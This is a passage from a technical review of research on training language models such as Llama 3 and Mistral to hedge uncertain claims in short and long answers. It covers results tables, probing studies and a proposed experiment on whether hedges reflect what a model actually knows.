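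The researchers then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in three ways, each with about 40,000 SFT examples and 20,000 DPO pairs. Short training uses TriviaQA questions. The target is a refusal such as "I am not sure what the answer is" unless the model got the question right all ten times. Long training uses the rewritten paragraphs of *LoGU*. Mixed training takes 70% of its examples from the long set and 30% from the short one. None of the training data comes from *UNCLE*.

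The last column of the next two tables is calculated. If u is the share of facts the model doesn't know, then

known facts hedged = UUR × u / (1 − u) × (1 − UA) / UA.

Calculating u from the other rates gives about 38.5% for Llama and 41.6% for Mistral. Comparing this column with the UUR column shows how selective the hedging is. All figures are percentages, and "none" means the original model with the hedging instruction.

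Results for long answers:

| Model and training | FA | UA | KCR | EA | Unknown facts hedged (UUR) | Known facts hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 58.0 | 41.2 | 81.6 | 50.7 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Llama, short | 56.7 | 48.4 | 73.7 | 50.5 | 13.4 | 9 |
| Llama, mixed | 58.5 | 56.1 | 65.7 | 53.6 | 34.2 | 17 |
| Llama, long | 51.5 | 59.6 | 57.6 | 51.1 | 40.7 | 17 |
| Mistral, none | 52.7 | 46.7 | 78.9 | 46.9 | 2.2 | 2 |
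| Mistral, short | 53.4 | 51.9 | 79.5 | 47.0 | 10.8 | 7 |
| Mistral, mixed | 56.9 | 54.6 | 61.2 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 26 |
| Mistral, long | 53.3 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 52.0 | 37.8 | 18 |

Results for short answers:

| Model and training | FA | UA | KCR | EA | Unknown facts hedged (UUR) | Known facts hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 63.3 | 42.3 | 89.2 | 55.8 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Llama, short | 69.2 | 62.6 | 79.5 | 63.7 | 38.6 | 14 |
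| Llama, mixed | 69.3 | 62.0 | 79.4 | 63.5 | 38.1 | 15 |
| Llama, long | 79.3 | 55.0 | 61.0 | 65.0 | 71.3 | 37 |
| Mistral, none | 58.8 | 25.9 | 89.7 | 53.8 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Mistral, short | 69.8 | 56.7 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 45.8 | 23 |
| Mistral, mixed | 64.1 | 54.9 | 81.9 | 59.5 | 28.1 | 16 |
| Mistral, long | 70.1 | 51.6 | 62.7 | 60.8 | 58.1 | 37 |

(For Mistral's short answers after short and long training, the formula gives one or two points more than KCR leaves room for, so the table shows the most that KCR allows. Mistral's long-answer EA of 47.0 after short training also looks like a slip, since its other rates imply about 51.)

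Training on short answers barely carries over to paragraphs. In short answers, Llama hedges 39% of its unknown facts and 14% of its known ones. In paragraphs, it hedges 13% and 9%, so its few hedges are hardly selective.

Training on long answers carries over to short ones. The Llama trained on long answers hedges 71% of the facts it doesn't know and 37% of those it does, a gap of 34 points, compared with 24 for the Llama trained on short answers. For Mistral, both kinds of training give a gap of a little over 20 points. The models trained on long answers separate known from unknown facts about as well as those trained on short answers, or better, but they hedge much more often.

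The results of long training on long answers are less impressive than the rise in UUR suggests. For every 100 facts requested, Llama adds about 15 hedges on facts it doesn't know but correctly states about 15 fewer of the facts it does know, so EA barely changes. FA falls from 58.0% to 51.5%, although the same recipe raised Llama's FA on ASQA and on all three collections used to train it.

The most likely reason is that those earlier tests let the model choose what to write about. Its training targets hedge at most one claim in five and drop the other refuted claims. Dropping them raises FA when the question doesn't ask for those facts, but counts as an error when it does. After long training, the share of known facts that Llama neither states correctly nor hedges rises from 17% to 25%, as it would if Llama had begun leaving out facts it knew. Mistral's share does not rise, so the explanation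 may not apply to both models. Counting omitted facts separately from wrong ones would show whether it is right.

Mixed training gives both models their best EA on long answers. On short answers, Llama hedges almost exactly as it does after short training, while Mistral does worse than after training on either length alone. As the researchers raised the share of long examples from 10% to 90%, Mistral's EA on short answers fell by about 8%, while its EA on long answers rose and then declined. The researchers say they have not yet found a method that works well for both lengths.

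### Why the transfer runs one way

The researchers suggest that long answers involve uncertainty about several facts at once, so a model that has learned to handle them can easily handle a single fact. Their experiment can't isolate that cause because the two training sets differ in more than length.

The training examples also differ in subject matter. The short ones are trivia questions, while the long ones describe people, objects and other entities, much as the test does. Biographies make up about a third of the *UNCLE* questions. Some of the long training's advantage may come from this resemblance to the test, but that can't explain why the short-trained models hedge so much less in paragraphs than in short answers about the same facts.

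The form of the hedges may explain that. The short targets replace the whole answer with a refusal. A model writing a paragraph about a film would need a new kind of sentence to express doubt about the producer and still go on to describe the awards. The long targets contain sentences such as "I am not sure when she was born", which also work as complete short answers.

The long-trained model also gets far more practice at expressing uncertainty, even though the training sets have the same number of examples. An average long answer has about 25 to 30 claims and several hedges, whereas a short answer involves a single decision to answer or refuse.

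Prompting produces a similar gap between the formats, so fine-tuning is not the only cause. With ten worked examples of hedged answers in its prompt, Llama hedged 86% of its unknown facts in short answers but only 12.5% in paragraphs. The hedging in short answers was hardly selective, since KCR fell to 23%, but it is clearly easier to make the model hedge one line than hedge within a paragraph.

A better comparison would use the same facts in both training sets. The *LoGU* procedure already turns hedged claims into short questions to test whether the model can answer them correctly. Researchers could train one model on those questions and another on the paragraphs, with equal numbers of hedges. If the model trained on questions still hedged poorly in paragraphs, the cause would be length or form rather than subject.

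### Different hedges for the same fact

Untrained models rarely hedge the same facts in short answers and in paragraphs. In one comparison, Mistral 7B hedged 14.5% of the facts in short answers, but it hedged only about one in 70 of those facts in the paragraph as well. Whether these models hedge a fact therefore depends on more than whether they know it.

The published figures for trained models are harder to use. They show the short-trained Llama hedging 40% of all facts in both formats, but its UA and UUR imply that it hedged only about 11% of facts in paragraphs. The paper's text and the caption also describe one category of mismatch in opposite ways.

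The main results still give a lower bound on the share of facts that a model hedged in only one format. The long-trained Llama hedged about 26% of all facts in paragraphs and 50% in short answers, so it must have treated at least 24% of them differently. The same subtraction gives a minimum of about 12% to 24% for five of the six trained models. The sixth, Llama with mixed training, hedged nearly equal shares in both formats, though not necessarily the same facts.

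Five of the six trained models, all but Mistral with mixed training, hedge less in paragraphs than when asked for a fact alone. A model may recall a fact less reliably in the middle of a paragraph, but that would justify more hedging there. The untrained models' lower KCR in long answers suggests that recall is less reliable, although omissions account for some of the difference.

*UNCLE* covers five kinds of entity, but the published results pool them, so we can't tell whether a model trained partly on biographies hedges worse about diseases than about people.

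The models trained in these four studies have 7 to 13 billion parameters, and none is a reasoning model. The tests are in English, and the longest answers run to a few hundred words, so they are weak evidence about a ten-page report, where the model must keep its hedges consistent from one page to the next. The closest evidence on newer models comes from Liu and Cohan, who prompted GPT-5 without training it and found that its hedge phrases changed meaning between datasets. A larger model may therefore still need training examples from each subject it will write about.

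## Does a hedge report what the model knows?

A model can hedge well on new subjects without drawing on its own uncertainty, if it has learned rules that hold there too. Wang and Zhang raise this doubt about models that state their confidence on request, because the number they give may reflect a learned way of talking. A model that follows the rule "hedge the dates of obscure people" will keep hedging a date even after further training has taught it that date. An experienced reader also learns little from its hedges that they couldn't have guessed.

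### Three explanations for one hedge

Suppose a trained model writes of Ilse Marant, "I am not sure who employed her", and its sampled answers about her employer do vary. The hedge is well placed, but at least three explanations fit it:

- The model carries some internal trace of how unsure it is about her employer, and training has linked the hedge to that trace.
- The model doesn't recognize Marant's name, and it hedges much of what it writes about people it doesn't recognize.
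- The model has learned that employers, dates and prizes are often wrong in biographies, and it hedges them whoever the person is.

Good scores don't show which one is at work, but changing the question or the model can.

| What changes | If the hedge follows uncertainty about the claim | If it follows recognition of the name | If it follows the type of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question concerns a famous engineer whose employer the model doesn't know | Hedge stays | Hedge disappears | Hedge stays |
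| The question concerns Marant's birthplace, which the model gives consistently | Hedge disappears | Hedge stays | Depends on how often birthplaces are wrong |
| A different model answers, one that has learned Marant's employer but finds her name no more familiar | Hedge disappears | Hedge stays | Hedge stays |

A model may also combine rules, for instance by hedging employers only for people it doesn't recognize. It would then state Marant's birthplace without hedging, just as a model with access to its uncertainty would. The cleanest test is therefore to change what the model knows about one claim while keeping the name and type of claim the same.

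Recognizing a name is also a kind of self-knowledge, since a name familiar to one model may be new to another. But it is coarse, because it gives the same signal for Marant's birthplace as for her employer, though the model states the birthplace far more consistently.

### Training Llama on Mistral's errors

In one test, *LoGU* trained Llama3-8B on targets built from Mistral's answers, so the hedges in those targets marked Mistral's errors instead of Llama's own. UA still measures whether Llama lacks the facts it hedges.

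| Test set and training | UA, own errors | UA, Mistral's errors | FA, own errors | FA, Mistral's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, SFT | 69.7 | 69.6 | 58.5 | 46.8 |
| Biographies, SFT and DPO | 70.9 | 68.1 | 71.4 | 69.2 |
| LongFact, SFT | 44.8 | 43.2 | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| LongFact, SFT and DPO | 47.5 | 44.1 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
| WildHallu, SFT | 44.6 | 48.2 | 78.9 | 76.5 |
| WildHallu, SFT and DPO | 52.8 | 50.6 | 86.0 | 82.7 |

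With SFT alone, using Mistral's errors barely changes UA on biographies, lowers it slightly on LongFact and raises it on WildHallu. After DPO, using them lowers UA on all three sets by 2.2 to 3.4 points. *LoGU* concludes that another model's text is good enough for SFT, but that DPO needs the model's own errors to put the hedges in the right places.

DPO helps more when the training data uses Llama's own errors than when it uses Mistral's. With Llama's errors, adding DPO raises UA by 1.2, 2.7 and 8.2 points on the three sets. With Mistral's, the changes are −1.5, 0.9 and 2.4 points. On biographies, the model trained with Mistral's errors scores slightly below an untrained Llama with ten hedged examples in its prompt, which reached 69.1%.

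The loss looks small, though, when measured against chance. By the earlier estimates for random hedging, Llama trained on its own errors beats chance by 22.8 points on biographies, 33.0 on LongFact and 27.2 on WildHallu. Trained on Mistral's errors, it beats chance by 20.0, 29.6 and 25.0 points, or about nine-tenths as much.

This suggests that most of what makes a claim difficult is shared between models. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compared three other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that, on average, two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions.

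Both readings can be true, and neither establishes where the hedges come from. If Mistral's errors match Llama's about 80% of the time, they are a noisy but usable guide to what Llama doesn't know. Llama could therefore learn to consult its own uncertainty from Mistral's errors, just as it could learn rules about names and dates from its own. The differences after DPO are also only two or three points, and the results don't include error ranges from repeated training runs.

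The test would be much more informative if the researchers asked Mistral, as well as Llama, the short questions behind UA. If Llama, after training on Mistral's errors, still hedged facts that Mistral knows and Llama doesn't, it would have to be using information of its own.

### Which types of claim models hedge

*LoGU* also used GPT-4o to sort the hedges in biographies into eight categories. After training, dates made up 26% of the hedges for Mistral and 39% for Llama. Prompted models more often hedged vague matters such as a person's early life.

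A habit of hedging dates would produce this pattern, but so would real uncertainty, because exact dates are easy to get wrong. The training targets also encourage hedges about dates, since a wrong date is easily rewritten as "I am not sure when". The share of hedges that are about dates is informative only when compared with the share of the model's wrong claims that are about dates. If dates also made up 39% of Llama's errors, its hedges would simply reflect where it makes errors.

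The unjustified hedges are better evidence. They were spread fairly evenly across the categories. A model that hedged every date would also hedge the dates it knew, so unless it knew very few, its unjustified hedges would be concentrated in dates. It therefore seems unlikely that the model hedges by type alone. It could still be following a rule that combines types with names, such as hedging the dates of unfamiliar people, which would produce fewer unjustified hedges.

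To hold the type of claim constant, researchers could take birth dates alone and compare how often a model hedges dates it knows with how often it hedges dates it doesn't. The *UNCLE* data would support this comparison, though the fame of the entities would still vary.

### What unfamiliar training examples teach

A model has to learn in training to hedge when it doesn't know the answer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied how this happens by changing only the answers to training questions the model couldn't answer.

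Their hypothesis starts from what a model can learn from such a question. It has little stored knowledge that links the question to its answer, but it can still reduce its training loss by learning what kind of answer unfamiliar questions usually receive. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" and define it as

P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ L(P, s_i) over the unfamiliar examples,

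where s_i is the target answer or reward for example i and L is the loss. The guess is the same for every unfamiliar question. Under SFT, it is the mix of target answers in the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predict that the model will fall back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

They tested this by training two Llama 2 7B models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first model's training data, the correct letters were spread evenly from A to D. The second model's data had the same familiar examples, but the targets for the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached half B and half C.

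The TriviaQA experiment bears more directly on hedging. The researchers drew 12 answers to each question from the model before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones as a measure of unfamiliarity. They then trained three versions:

| Training answers | Behavior as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More "I don't know" |
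| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random | No change in how often it says "I don't know" |

The random version is the crucial control because it was trained to say "I don't know" as often as the version with matched answers, but it didn't learn when to say it. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model to hedge without linking the hedges to what it knows. Whether the model learns that link depends on where the hedges appear in the training targets. The matched version applied what it learned to questions it hadn't trained on, which shows that the model has some signal of unfamiliarity.

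Rewards shape the fallback in the same way. In another experiment, models gained 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions, they guessed when declining also lost 3 points and declined when it carried no penalty. Each choice gives the better score, since a random guess among four options loses 1.75 points on average (0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3).

Long answers need a reward model, a separate model that predicts how good an answer is. Kang and colleagues trained two on fact-checked answers, one with answers from Llama 2 7B, the model they were fine-tuning, and the other with answers from GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 makes many true claims that Llama 2 can't verify, so the reward model trained on its answers learned to give high scores to unfamiliar claims. In biographies, 53% of the final model's claims were true with the GPT-3.5 reward model and 64% with the Llama 2 one.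 For summaries of books and films, the figures were 54% and 80%. Both final models made about the same number of true claims, but the one trained with the Llama 2 reward model made far fewer false ones.

The mismatched test in *LoGU* may show the same effect. After SFT on Mistral's targets, Llama's FA on biographies was 46.8%, down from 51.9% before any training. Mistral's targets state without hedging what Mistral got right, including facts that Llama doesn't know, so they teach Llama to assert unfamiliar claims confidently. The hedges elsewhere in the targets kept UA steady, so UA alone would not have shown the drop in FA.

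These experiments are less encouraging for hedges meant to express degrees of doubt. A single fallback for everything unfamiliar can produce "I don't know", but it can't distinguish a claim with a sample agreement of 0.3 from one with 0.6. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers fully unfamiliar questions and that partial familiarity, where words such as "possibly" and "likely" apply, needs more work.

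The experiments also do not separate the three explanations. The unfamiliarity measure counts a model's errors on a question, and those errors may come from an obscure name, a difficult type of fact or a gap specific to that model.

### Signals for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on what the signal might be from models' internal activations. The study examined two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. It used sparse autoencoders, which break these activations into many features, only a few of them active at once.

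The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if every answer was wrong, and discarded the cases in between. Then they looked for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other. The best ones appeared in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. For example, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

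To test whether these features affect behavior, the researchers asked chat versions of the models about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma model made it decline to answer nearly every time. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, the model declined much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature could make the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. Random features served as a comparison. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

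The push was about twice the normal magnitude of the model's activations at that point, so the result shows that the feature can cause a refusal, but not how strongly it acts in ordinary use. Removing the direction gives better evidence that the model normally relies on it.

The features came from the base model, yet they controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reused a mechanism the base model already had. Training on hedged targets might do the same, which would explain why it can work with a few thousand examples.

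This strongly supports name recognition as one source of hedging, but it doesn't show that models track uncertainty about single claims. The "unknown" feature activates at the end of an entity's name, before the model reaches any particular fact, so it can't by itself distinguish uncertainty about Marant's birthplace from uncertainty about her employer. Ferrando and colleagues caution that this form of self-knowledge doesn't imply others.

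They also found a feature closer to doubt about a specific question. Among questions that a chat version of Gemma 2B tried to answer, this feature, measured before the answer began, distinguished the right answer from the wrong one in about 73% of random pairs. In ordinary text, it activates on passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. But the comparison mixed different entities, so the feature may partly reflect how familiar each name was. Comparing right and wrong answers about the same entity would rule this out.

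### How hedge words and confidence numbers arise

A model might have a signal of doubt and still write a sentence without a hedge. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, looked for the features that produce the hedge itself. They gave Qwen3-4B short stories, such as one about a pencil hidden in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the model should say where the pencil is. If it rules out only one, the model should write "might" or "could", say that it doesn't know, or give a low confidence score.

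The model was reliably certain when it had enough information. Without enough information, it was wrongly certain in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a number from 1 to 5.

The model's certain answers came from a broad set of shared features, while its uncertain answers depended on a small dedicated group. Suppressing the 20 strongest uncertainty features on stories the model had hedged correctly cut its success rate from 99% to zero. Suppressing the corresponding certainty features changed nothing. Strengthening the uncertainty features on 34 stories where the model had been wrongly certain made it hedge on 32 of them.

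This model thus expresses certainty by default and hedges only when something activates the features that override that default. A plain statement may mean only that those features failed to activate, so it is weak evidence that the model is certain. The default may also help explain why models that haven't been trained to hedge do so rarely, even when their samples disagree.

The same features corrected 30 of 82 errors with "I don't know", but only one of 241 errors in the numerical scores. "Possibly" and "60% confidence" may therefore not express the same internal state, at least in this model. The study covers one small model. Because the stories contain all the information needed, it concerns how a model produces a hedge and provides little evidence about whether the hedge would reflect gaps in the model's memory.

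The numerical confidence a model reports also depends on how someone asks for it. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept the answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for their confidence in different but equivalent ways. The scores moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and for 4% to 9% of answers they crossed an 80% threshold. If the scores were direct readings of one internal quantity, they should not change with the phrasing.

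Confidence given along with the answer still ranked right answers above wrong ones in about 94% to 96% of pairs, compared with 77% to 79% for agreement with three more samples. These figures are rough, because agreement among so few samples is a crude measure and each model made fewer than ten errors. They suggest that a confidence number can help distinguish right answers from wrong ones even if it isn't a stable report of the model's state.

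### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

A model with private access to its own uncertainty should predict its own errors better than another model trained the same way to predict them. If it instead relies on how famous a name is or what type of claim it is making, the other model should do just as well, because it can use the same cues.

Most such comparisons have found that a model has little or no advantage in predicting its own correctness. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Mistral models often estimated the correctness of LLaMA models' answers better than the LLaMA models themselves did. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tests models from five families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and finds no consistent benefit from having a model predict its own correctness, with or without fine-tuning.

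A related test has models predict their own behavior instead of their correctness. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned from examples of its own behavior and from examples of the other's. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

Some results support the opposite conclusion. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its other answers. The model's own explanations helped more than those from other models, even stronger ones. Models that reason at length before answering may have an advantage because they see their own reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't reason this way.

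Ashuach and colleagues suggest why tests of correctness tend to find no private knowledge. If two models are both right or both wrong on 80% of questions, either can predict the other's errors by predicting its own. Any private knowledge would show up only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly. One classifier used that model's own internal activations as it read the question, and the others used the activations of different models. The researchers trained all the classifiers on the full set of questions but scored them only on those where the models' results differed. If they had trained only on those questions, a classifier using another model's activations could have scored well by predicting that model's result and reversing it.

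Across all questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over those of the best outside model. On the questions where models differed, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions, in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but no advantage for mathematics. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, which would be expected if it came from the model retrieving its own memories.

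So models do seem to have a modest amount of private information about which facts they can recall, but prediction on these disputed questions was much less accurate overall. A classifier that reads activations also differs from a trained hedge, because the activations may contain information that doesn't influence the word the model writes.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

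The decisive experiment would teach two copies of one model different facts about the same people. Researchers could invent 1,000 engineers like Ilse Marant. For half the engineers, they would train copy A on many short texts that give the birthplace and copy B on texts that give the employer. For the other half, they would swap the two kinds of text. Every name would then appear equally often in each copy's training texts, and each copy would learn as many birthplaces as employers.

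Both copies would next receive the same hedging training, using real people only. FUT would be a convenient choice because its design aims to leave the answers themselves unchanged. Finally, each copy would write a paragraph about every engineer that had to include both facts. For Marant, whose birthplace copy A has learned and whose employer copy B has learned, the explanations predict different results:

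| What the hedge follows | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the claim | Hedges her employer | Hedges her birthplace |
| Recognition of the name | Treats both claims alike | Treats both claims alike |
| Type of claim | Hedges whichever type is more often wrong | Hedges the same type as copy A |

The score would be how often a copy hedges claims it hasn't learned, minus how often the other copy, which has learned them, hedges the same claims. If copies hedge 60% of the facts they lack and 20% of the facts they have, the score is 40 points. It would be zero if hedges depended only on names, types or a combination of the two.

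The researchers would have to use short questions to confirm that each copy had learned the facts in its texts, and they would need to count omitted facts separately. They could also vary how many texts mention each fact, which should vary the sample agreement, and see whether the hedges change from "possibly" to "very likely" as agreement rises. A score near zero would be harder to interpret than a high one, because a model may recall facts from a late round of training differently from those it learned at the start.

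*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to this design, though it used numerical probabilities instead of hedges. The study compared two models with the same architecture and 12 billion parameters each. Model A had trained on four passes through a high-quality collection of text, and model B on one pass through that collection plus a larger body of web text. Each then learned to estimate the probability that it could answer a TriviaQA question. The study focused on test questions that only one of the models answered correctly.

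| | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average estimate | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average estimate | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Both models saw the same questions, so the fame of the entity and the type of fact were constant within each column. The estimates shifted with each model's own knowledge, but only by 5 to 7 points. The shift may be small partly because the questions on which two similar models differ are often ones that each gets right only some of the time.

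The difference could also reflect general rules, such as model B learning that it does well on subjects common on the web. To check, the researchers trained both models on the same record of which questions one of them could answer. On B's record, the model that started as B ranked 87.2% of pairs correctly, and the one that started as A ranked 84.6%. On A's record, both ranked 86.3% correctly. Kadavath and colleagues call the results "mixed but encouraging".

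They also changed what a model knew about a question by putting the facts into the prompt. A model with 52 billion parameters estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. The question was identical, so a rule about its subject or type can't explain the change. But an answer in the prompt may be easier for the model to detect than a fact in its memory.

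No study described here has made the same comparison with hedges in long answers. A first version could use the answers already collected for *UNCLE* instead of invented engineers. It would select the facts that the original Llama got right in all five tries and the original Mistral never did, and the reverse, then fill in the same two-by-two table with the trained models' hedge rates. Comparing the diagonals would cancel out differences in how often each model hedges overall.
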